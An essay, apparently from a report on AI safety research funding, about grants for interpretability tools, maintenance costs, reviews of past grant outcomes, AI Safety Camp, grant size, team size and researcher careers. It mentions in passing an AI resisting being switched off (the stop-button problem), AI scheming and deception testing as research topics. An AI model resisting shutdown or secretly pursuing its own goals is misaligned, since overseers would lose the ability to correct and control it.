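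Nanda suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months, and disclosed that several of Nanda's own projects would benefit. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when funding tools, because a tool's users know best whether it is useful.

Neuronpedia is a website for browsing *features*, patterns of activity inside a model that often correspond to a recognisable concept. A researcher can look up a feature, see which text activates it most strongly, and use it to steer the model. Johnny Lin started the site in 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations of what individual neurons in a small model responded to. Early support included $2,500 through Manifund and a three-month grant. As that grant ran out, Lin was paying for some of the servers himself.

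In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and rebuilt the site for researchers, with a year of funding from the LTFF. Later that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $133,000 for Decode Research, the team behind the site (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). A funder who judged Neuronpedia by how many researchers used it in its first few months might well have stopped paying.

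A website also has running costs that a downloadable library doesn't. Decode Research asked for a separate grant on Manifund to produce pages for 40 million features in one family of models. The team expected to spend all of it on compute, including paying for an AI model to write the explanations.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts models that are too big for most researchers to run. The largest one it lists, Llama-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and holding them takes eleven 80-gigabyte chips. With nnsight, the project's software library, a researcher can write an experiment on a laptop and run it remotely on NDIF's copy of the model. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* stresses that users can change the model's internal calculations as well as read them.

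The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for NDIF. The computer scientist David Bau leads the project, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, describes the plan to run NDIF on NCSA's DeltaAI cluster. NDIF is partly a compute programme, since every experiment uses chip time. But many people can share one loaded copy of a model, so each of them doesn't have to rent eleven chips that sit idle while they think about the results. The award is 60 times the usual limit for a small grant, which shows that some useful tools are too expensive for small funders.

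Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models. A researcher supplies the tasks and a way to score the answers, and Inspect sends the tasks to the model, runs any tools the model needs and records what happened. The institute's staff developed it, so the British government paid for most of the work. The Inspect Evals collection runs on Inspect, so its small grant through Manifund built on a much larger public investment.

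### Counting users

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Many software projects run automated tests whenever someone changes the code, and each test can download a fresh copy of every library the project uses. One busy team may therefore generate thousands of downloads, while a researcher who installs a library once and relies on it for two years adds only one.

The number of projects that depend on a library is a somewhat better measure. In a comment on Meyer's Manifund request, one supporter said that more than 500 public code repositories depend on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. At $50 an hour, the full $30,000 that Meyer asked for is worth 600 hours, so the grant would break even if each project saved 72 minutes. Many of the 500 are probably abandoned or were just exercises. If a tenth are active, each has to save 12 hours, which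 still seems plausible for people who would otherwise write and debug similar code themselves.

Lists of papers that used a tool also need careful reading. The project page for TransformerLens has a gallery of eight pieces of research that used the library, and Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of them. The gallery is therefore weak evidence that strangers found the library useful, though it stops in 2023 and must leave out a lot. The library's use in teaching is better evidence. Callum McDougall, who wrote the interpretability tutorials for the training programme ARENA, called it invaluable in creating the course.

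The best evidence that Neuronpedia is useful is who chooses to work with it. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF in January 2026 and was still reporting new tools in October. Anthropic and Google have enough engineers to build their own site, so they presumably think researchers already use this one.

### Keeping a tool working

The hardest part of funding a tool is paying to maintain it after launch. Models change and maintainers leave, and both have been problems for TransformerLens.

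The library originally contained its own rewritten version of every type of model it supported, so adding a new type took a lot of work. In spring 2024 Joseph Bloom asked Meyer to become the main maintainer. Meyer explains in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many changes proposed by volunteers had been waiting a long time for a reply. Working part-time, he dealt with all of them within a month and added about 30 to the library. He also wanted contributors to show that a rewritten model gave the same outputs as the original, which was a lot to ask at the time.

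Meyer's 2025 grant was for a different design, which keeps the model's original code and adds a layer around it for recording and changing activations. He expected to have a test version within two months. The finished version came out in April 2026, after more than a year of work, and by then Meyer had stepped back. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) describes taking over as the main maintainer that February. The handover seems to have gone well, largely because Larson had already been contributing for several months and Meyer was still available to help. The new version supports about 9,000 models, up from about 200.

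Upgrades also take users' time. The old version of TransformerLens adjusted a model's parameters when loading it, and the new one doesn't, so an older analysis may give different numbers unless the researcher turns on a compatibility mode. The migration guide also lists options missing from the new loading method, including one for spreading a model across several chips. If 200 users spend three hours each adapting their code, their time is worth $30,000, which equals the cost of building the tool in the example above.

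Funders rarely pay to maintain shared tools. The LTFF's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 covers 141 grants. Several funded new tools, but only one of the published descriptions mentions maintaining anything. It describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that looked after about 15 websites and other projects for people in AI safety or trying to enter it.

The fund's managers disagreed about the grant but approved it in a vote. Two who examined the application in detail weren't convinced it met the funding bar, and some worried the group was doing too many things, not all of them well. Habryka, then a manager of the fund, wasn't very enthusiastic about any single project on the list, but had heard of many people who had benefited. Habryka thought good infrastructure work often helps in small ways that are spread across many people and hard to see.

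Habryka's point explains a lot of the bias towards new tools. A funder can try out a new tool, whereas successful maintenance mostly means that nothing breaks. The LTFF's closure may make the bias worse, because EA Funds describes its replacement as a source of early-stage funding. An established library that needs $20,000 a year indefinitely doesn't fit that description well.

Some shared tools are discontinued. The interpretability company Goodfire released an interface for exploring and steering Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models. According to a notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the interface and the service that let other programs use it have been deprecated since February 2026. Researchers can still download the model, but those whose experiments depended on Goodfire's service have to find another way to run them.

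Neuronpedia reduced this risk by publishing its code and more than four terabytes of data, so that anyone can run a copy. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the team put most major changes on hold for two months to tidy and document the code. A funder could reasonably make publishing code and data a condition of a grant, but would then have to pay for the preparation time too.

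A large funder of biomedical research has treated software maintenance as a goal in its own right. In 2019 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, started the Essential Open Source Software for Science programme, which paid for upkeep, documentation and community work on software that scientists already used. Those grants also ran for fixed periods, so a project still had to find new money when its grant ended.

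### Whether coding agents replace shared tools

AI coding agents are the strongest reason to doubt that tools still need grants. In 2025 the Neuronpedia team gave Anthropic's Claude Code one instruction, and it assembled a new steering app from the site's components without any corrections. Agents have improved a lot since then. A researcher who can get a custom tool in an afternoon may have little use for a shared one.

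Agents reduce the cost of building a tool, but they also reduce the hours it saves. Suppose writing your own version used to take 20 hours a year and now takes two. Each user in the example then saves only $100, so 200 users save $20,000 a year. That only covers the upkeep, so the savings never repay the cost of building the tool. If agents also cut the building and upkeep costs by nine-tenths, each dollar spent on the tool saves as much as before, though the total savings are smaller. The case for a grant therefore depends on which costs agents don't reduce.

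Hosting costs money no matter who writes the code. Llama-3.1-405B needs eleven chips, and someone has to pay to compute and store 40 million feature pages.

Agents make code cheaper to write and check, but checking still costs much less when researchers share one tool. If 200 researchers each have an agent write their own version and spend five hours making sure it is right, the checking costs $50,000 at $50 an hour. Spending 100 hours checking one shared version costs $5,000. Mistakes in interpretability code can be hard to notice, because a program that reads the wrong activations may still produce believable numbers. Larson is building a Claude-based tool that drafts the code to support each new type of model, but anyone who adds a model to TransformerLens still has to run tests that compare its outputs with those of the original.

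Shared standards also keep some of their value even when a group could write its own testing software in a day. If two groups test the same model for deception with their own programs, their results may differ because the programs word the questions or score the answers differently. Using the same test in Inspect removes much of the uncertainty about why results differ.

This makes a grant to write another small analysis tool look much less worthwhile than it did in 2023. The case for funding hosting, testing and the review of outside contributions has weakened less. Lin wrote in 2025 that Neuronpedia's collaborations were limited by engineers' time, including time spent checking each new feature with the researcher who wanted it. Agents can now do more of the engineering, but they also make it easy for outsiders to submit more code than one part-time maintainer can review.

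## What became of past small grants and whether recipients carried on

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) publicly explained its grant decisions far more often than it reported their results. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), by Nuño Sempere, an outsider, is the best account of those results. Sempere looked up the recipients of 23 grants from late 2018 and early 2019, who had by then had at least two years to produce something.

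Sempere worked alone and relied mostly on short searches of Google and two web forums popular with AI safety researchers. Contacting every recipient would have taken much more work. Sempere counted a grant as a success if it had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
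| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they made up 41% of the money. In his summary, Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than the table suggests, and calls it intuitively disappointing.

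There was too little information to judge six of the grants, about a quarter of the total, and these were also the largest on average. They weren't necessarily failures, because when Sempere followed up on some of them, a few turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere also left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

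Two published examples of successful grants are $39,000 to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment and $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Miles's videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after crediting Miles's other sources of income, and considered both figures cheap. Nobody knew whether any of the viewers had become researchers or donors. The Moscow centre's organiser said the grant kept it open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs.

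The table can't show whether hits-based giving worked, because it doesn't measure how large the successes were. One of the six best grants could have done more good than the other 22 combined. The sample is also small. If one grant in twenty is a big success, there is a 31% chance that a group of 23 contains none.

Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to do much better. It makes sense for funders to pay people who have started for free and shown that they can do the work, but this rules out anyone who can't afford to work for free.

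### Later reviews

Later public checks on the LTFF's results have been patchier. *Review of Past Grants* went through the EA Funds database and picked out a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the review found no mention of the game online.

One reply to *Review of Past Grants* pointed out that the LTFF made the grant when money was unusually plentiful, partly because of FTX. It also said that anyone who wanted GiveWell-style analysis should give to global health charities instead. GiveWell specialises in evaluating those charities, whose results are much easier to measure.

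GiveWell's experience is a good argument for reviewing past grants. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes how GiveWell staff checked a past grant and found it about twice as cost-effective as they had expected. One of them concluded that GiveWell's pre-grant estimates are pretty noisy. Estimates for AI safety grants are presumably even noisier.

When the LTFF closed, its outgoing lead wrote in the EA Funds announcement that its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. The announcement included no figures on outcomes. Reviewing all 820 of the fund's grants, at four hours each and $100 an hour, would cost $328,000, or just under 1% of the money the fund gave away. Reviewing a random sample of 100 grants would cost $40,000, and the sample would be more than four times the size of Sempere's.

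### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams with a mentor. Each team works on a project, usually part-time and online, and writes up its findings. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, Arb Research tried to count the researchers who wouldn't have entered the field without the camp.

Arb tracked 101 attendees of three online camps. Twenty-one had no AI publications beforehand but later published something other than their camp project and its follow-ups. Arb then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

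Arb also surveyed participants from every camp. Only 24 of the 249 replied, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 1.6%, but Arb settled on an estimate of 5–10%.

The organisers proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. The cost per new researcher then ranges from $6,000 to $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. At the survey's rate of 1.6%, it would be about $37,000 to $190,000.

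For comparison, Arb estimated from the LTFF's database that funding an existing researcher cost about $80,000 a year. It tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher was slightly better value than funding a typical project. That conclusion depends on somebody else paying the new researcher afterwards, since otherwise the original funder would have to spend more than the initial $30,000.

The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. People apply to the camp because they are already interested in AI safety, so some of those eight might have published anyway. Arb also couldn't judge the quality of anyone's research. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed a conflict of interest. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community, though Holton, the main investigator, had no such connection.

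Holton later converted the result into quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), the Center for AI Safety's unit. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten QARYs of work, the camp produces about 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton thought this was similar to the Center's estimate for ML Safety Scholars, one of its courses.

That estimate depends mostly on the ten years of research. One reader objected that at the Center's 20% discount rate, even an endless career is worth only about five years of research today. Ten years are worth about 4.5. Holton accepted this, guessed that half of the new researchers would be engineers, whose work counts for little in the Center's model, and reduced the estimate to about 75. A three-year delay before they started would halve it. If they also left after three years of research instead of ten, it would fall to about 20. Whether people stay in the field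 therefore matters at least as much as how cheaply the camp recruits them.

### Grant size in other sciences

Other sciences have better data on whether small grants achieve more per dollar. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. The same federal agency had given all of them operating grants, which pay for things like supplies, fieldwork and students' salaries.

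Fortin and Currie compared four years of funding with four measures of impact: how many papers each researcher published, how often other people cited those papers, how often they cited the best-known one, and how many ranked among roughly the top 5% in the field. They fitted the equation

impact = *a* × *F*^*b*

where *F* is the researcher's funding. If *b* is 1, doubling the grant doubles the impact. If *b* is less than 1, large grants achieve less per dollar.

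Most of their estimates of *b* were below 1, and none was significantly above it. In ecology, *b* was 0.39 for the number of papers, so doubling a grant was associated with 31% more papers. Giving the same extra money to a second, similar researcher would have produced 100% more.

Small grants also did well at producing outstanding papers. A researcher with twice the average funding could expect 58% more citations for their best paper than a researcher with average funding. But impact varied so much between individuals that, on average, the well-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers who each had half as much money.

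Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact, and researchers whose grants grew didn't become more productive on average. Better researchers probably win larger grants, so these figures may understate how fast the returns to money fall.

The result doesn't transfer easily to independent researchers, because Canadian universities were already paying these people's salaries. Suppose a professor earns $100,000 and has a $25,000 grant, and that output is exactly proportional to the total spent. Doubling the grant raises the total from $125,000 to $150,000, so output rises by 20%. Fortin and Currie's method would give a *b* of about 0.26, which looks like steeply falling returns even though every dollar of total spending adds the same amount of output.

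The Canadian evidence supports small compute grants for people who already have an income much better than it supports small stipends. Funding a second professor is a bargain because the university pays the salary, but that saving disappears when the funder has to pay the second researcher's stipend.

Small grants can also work well for trying new ideas. The US National Science Foundation used to run a programme of small, fast grants for exploratory research. According to the Good Science Project, which writes about how governments fund science, one study found that one in ten of these grants led to transformative results, and that the foundation's staff used the programme less than they could have.

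### Small teams and disruptive research

People who favour small grants sometimes cite research on team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2019, and its findings became widely known.

Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite a study but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the study and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite only its references. Then

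disruption = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

A score near 1 means later researchers cite the study but not the earlier work it built on, while a score near −1 means they nearly always cite both.

Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Someone working alone was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. About two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for subject.

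In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that this was mostly a measurement error. Large teams cite more references, which automatically lowers the score. Suppose ten later papers cite a study, six without citing any of its references and four along with at least one of them, while ten others cite only the references. The score is (6 − 4) / 20 = 0.1. Now suppose the study had listed more references. Two of the six papers might also cite an added reference, and 30 more papers might cite only the references. The score would fall to (4 − 6) / 50 = −0.04, although the research is the same.

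Larger teams scored as more disruptive when Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until small and large teams had lists of similar length. They got the same result with a new index that compares a study with one reference at a time and averages the scores. They also note that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same fields and decades.

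Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), arguing that the new index classifies almost all important work as disruptive. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, the original index classified 107 as building on earlier work instead of displacing it, and the new one classifies 106 of those 107 as disruptive. The reason is partly mathematical. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper being scored can never produce a negative score, and most papers have many rarely cited references that pull the average up.

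Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references. Teams were still more likely than single authors to produce papers that built strongly on earlier work. This supports half of the original claim, but it doesn't show the half that matters for small grants, that small teams are more likely to produce the most disruptive work.

Wu and colleagues may be right that small teams are generally more disruptive than large ones, but they found that small teams funded by major government agencies were not. They suggested that reviewers might be too cautious, or that researchers might feel bound to the proposals that won them funding. A small grant with few conditions might avoid both problems, but they didn't test that. They also found exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mostly at conferences and the journal data are incomplete. AI safety research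 is closest to those fields, so this debate is a poor basis for deciding how to fund it.

### What recipients say about fast money

Fast Grants funded scientists working on COVID-19 in 2020. The application form took less than half an hour to fill in, and the first applicants had an answer within 48 hours. The programme made more than 260 grants from a fund of over $50 million, so the average was around $190,000, somewhat above the usual limit for a small grant.

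*What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), by the programme's founders Cowen, Collison and Hsu, reports a survey of recipients. Sixty-four per cent said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These figures are very high, but recipients may have answered favourably because the people surveying them had just given them money.

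The founders wrote in Future, an online magazine, that most recipients might eventually have found the money elsewhere. Their best guess was that the grants made some important work happen about six months sooner. They considered that a great success because thousands of people were dying every day.

Twenty reviewers each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on more than 6,000 applications, or four to eight minutes per application. At $100 an hour, their time would have cost $40,000 to $80,000, less than 0.2% of the grant money. The founders doubted that more time would have changed many of their decisions.

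An AI safety funder couldn't count on the same results. Fast Grants accepted only scientists who ran their own laboratories or research programmes and were already working on COVID-19. Universities had spent years training and selecting these scientists, so reviewers had much less to find out. Most of the scientists also had salaries, staff and equipment. A reviewer with eight minutes to judge a stranger's first AI safety project can't rely on any of this.

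### Where people go when a grant ends

A researcher whose stipend is ending can apply for another, start an organisation, take a job, begin a doctorate or leave the field. There is little data on these choices, and most of it comes from training programmes.

MATS reviewed a spring 2024 group of researchers it had supported for some extra months after the main programme. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were doing a PhD and 17% had not found work. Another 6% had a job at a technical safety organisation, and 6% were building skills in industry. The percentages fit a group of 18 people, so each 6% is probably one person.

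Most recipients had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of one who did. One co-founded Decode Research, the team behind Neuronpedia. Overall, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

That is lower than the roughly 80% that MATS reports for all its alumni, though the groups and dates differ. Alumni surveys may also make outcomes look better than they are. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 123 replies from 2025 and warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer.

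Some people move from one temporary position to the next. One analyst reviewed more than 600 public profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs in AI safety and related fields, and found that 139 had done at least one other fellowship. A second fellowship was probably a sensible next step for some of them, but others may have taken it because they couldn't find a job.

Renewal became harder for Long-Term Future Fund grantees after 2022. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues, but only 19.3% over the following eleven months, according to its next payout report. These figures cover all applicants, and people with a good first grant presumably did better, but renewal still wasn't automatic. One of the fictionalised borderline cases in the fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* is a six-month stipend for someone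 to continue independent safety research.

Short stipends make this worse. A researcher with a 70% chance of renewal each time would have a 34% chance of two unbroken years on six-month stipends, which require three renewals, and a 70% chance on one-year stipends, which require one. The LTFF's average response time was 54 days, so someone with six months of funding had to reapply after about four months, often before finishing a paper.

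Some projects grow from small beginnings. AI Safety Camp reports that projects begun at its camps later received $1.4 million in grants. A cooperation-modeling team from the third camp received $24,000 from one funder and then $50,000, $83,000 and $83,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most projects received far less than that team. At the time of Arb's assessment, grants to camp projects totaled about $600,000, and the median funded project had initially received $20,000.

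AI Safety Camp nearly closed. While running a programme for 130 people, its organisers had $7,000 in offers on Manifund and needed another $21,000 to run even a minimal version the next year. In their appeal, they wrote that their own savings were running out and that a programme is hard to restart once its organisers have moved on. The camp survived and later sought money for its eleventh edition, with 40 projects. By Arb's middle estimates, $21,000 is roughly the cost of producing one new researcher, so the camp could have closed over a small sum.

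### Working alone or in an organisation

People in the field disagree about whether funders should want researchers to stay independent. One LTFF manager said independent research was a trap for some people, who might spend years getting nowhere, without colleagues to tell them so, when they could have done good work elsewhere. The manager still expected many great things to come from independent research, and was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, which takes much longer.

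A possible remedy is to tell grantees they can stop at any time and return any unspent money. This costs the funder nothing, but it only helps people who have other options.

One of the founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued in 2023 that independent research was a stopgap for a field with too few organisations. People with children or established careers rarely want to live from one short grant to the next, and most people work better in a team. The founder suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each to work together for a year, even if they were fairly junior.

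That would cost as much as $1.5 million for one group, about ten times the usual limit for a small grant. The founder acknowledged being biased, having just started an organisation. The argument is also less urgent in one respect now that Coefficient Giving searches for founders and offers them millions of dollars.

A commenter in one of these debates, however, thought that independent researchers and very small organisations produced most of the best work. The commenter admitted that many people fail when they work alone, and that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire. But the commenter thought much of that output was ordinary engineering, and that some of it might make AI more dangerous by making models more capable.

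Both views could be true. If independent work varies more, it could have a lower average and still produce more of the very best results. A funder who believes in hits-based giving would accept the lower average. But the commenter's examples, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, are weak evidence about people working alone, because both were then teams of three or four people with serious funding.

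Sempere's review was somewhat favorable to the independent researchers. In a discussion of the results, Sempere said that most individuals with a research direction had clearly done well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. But Sempere acknowledged that a plan can look vague in hindsight because it failed.

Someone who needs only compute can test an idea in a month while keeping a job or a university place, and lose little by dropping it if it fails. The risk is much greater for someone who has resigned from a job to live on a stipend.

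### Who checks the work

Nearly all the evidence on past grants comes from people in the field assessing each other, which weakens it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers and funders who live in the same few cities, work in the same buildings and are often friends or partners. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.

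Many safety researchers publish on preprint sites or on LessWrong, a web forum, without waiting for peer review. They do so partly because review takes about three months even at fast conferences, and machine learning reviewers are overworked and sometimes have a chatbot do the review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed other reasons researchers gave for avoiding academic venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers.

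Critics think the work suffers. Researchers who study language with computers complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Another group compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the apes did.

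The success rates may partly reflect the community's own opinion of its research. Sempere searched the forums where the LTFF's grantees and managers post. Follow-on grants often come from funders who know each other, so they may not be independent approval. If a whole community overrates a line of research, its researchers will still get good reviews, more grants and jobs at safety organisations, and they will count as successes on every measure.

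There are some outside checks. In the MATS group, 75% of researchers published something, and a conference accepted 57% of those publications or their authors' work. Experiments on open-weight models are also cheap to repeat, and by repeating them other researchers found that the usual figure for emergent misalignment was too high. A funder that wanted to know its results better could pay a few academics with no ties to the field to read a random sample of its grantees' papers. At five hours per paper and $100 an hour, 50 papers would cost $25,000.

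### Compute without a stipend

None of these reviews separates compute from living costs, so none directly measures how compute grants do on their own. The closest evidence is Fortin and Currie's study of researchers in Canada. Those who also had large federal grants for buildings and major equipment had no more impact than those who didn't.

That is discouraging, but Fortin and Currie recorded only whether someone had such a grant, not how much it was worth or what it bought. Colleagues without a grant may have used the same equipment, which would hide any benefit. A researcher who needs a GPU for a specific experiment is also in a different position from a department that wants a new building.

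A grant from Fast Grants to Addgene is a more encouraging example. Addgene, a nonprofit that supplies laboratories with materials for molecular biology, was badly short of money when laboratories closed in 2020. The grant helped keep it going, which may have prevented delays to COVID-19 research around the world. But the grant was valuable because thousands of salaried scientists were waiting to use Addgene's materials.

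A compute grant can fund an experiment, but it doesn't cover living expenses for a researcher without an income. Suppose someone has left their job and spends $3,000 a month from savings. If they would have bought the compute themselves, a $1,000 compute grant makes their savings last ten more days. If they couldn't have afforded it, the grant makes the experiment possible, but their savings run out on the same date as before. EA Funds says that applicants who can't get money in time may have to choose a PhD or a safe job because they need money to live on.

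Someone with a full-time job doesn't have this problem and can continue for as long as they are willing to give up their weekends. Eight hours of safety research every weekend adds up to about 400 hours a year, which would cost a funder $20,000 at $100,000 per person-year.

By the time a compute grant ends, the experiment is usually finished and anyone can use the results, but a researcher whose stipend ends may have to stop halfway through a project, and the field can lose several years of training. Infrastructure can also become unavailable, as it did for outside researchers when the Center for AI Safety restricted access to its cluster, and tools gradually stop working without a paid maintainer.

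Compute grants can still help people without a stipend get one. Sempere found that grantees did better if they had already shown they could do the work, and a few hundred dollars of compute lets more people show that. A beginner with a surprising result from a $500 experiment has a much stronger application than one with only a plan. This works only if another funder is ready to pay for the next six months and decides before the researcher has to take another job.
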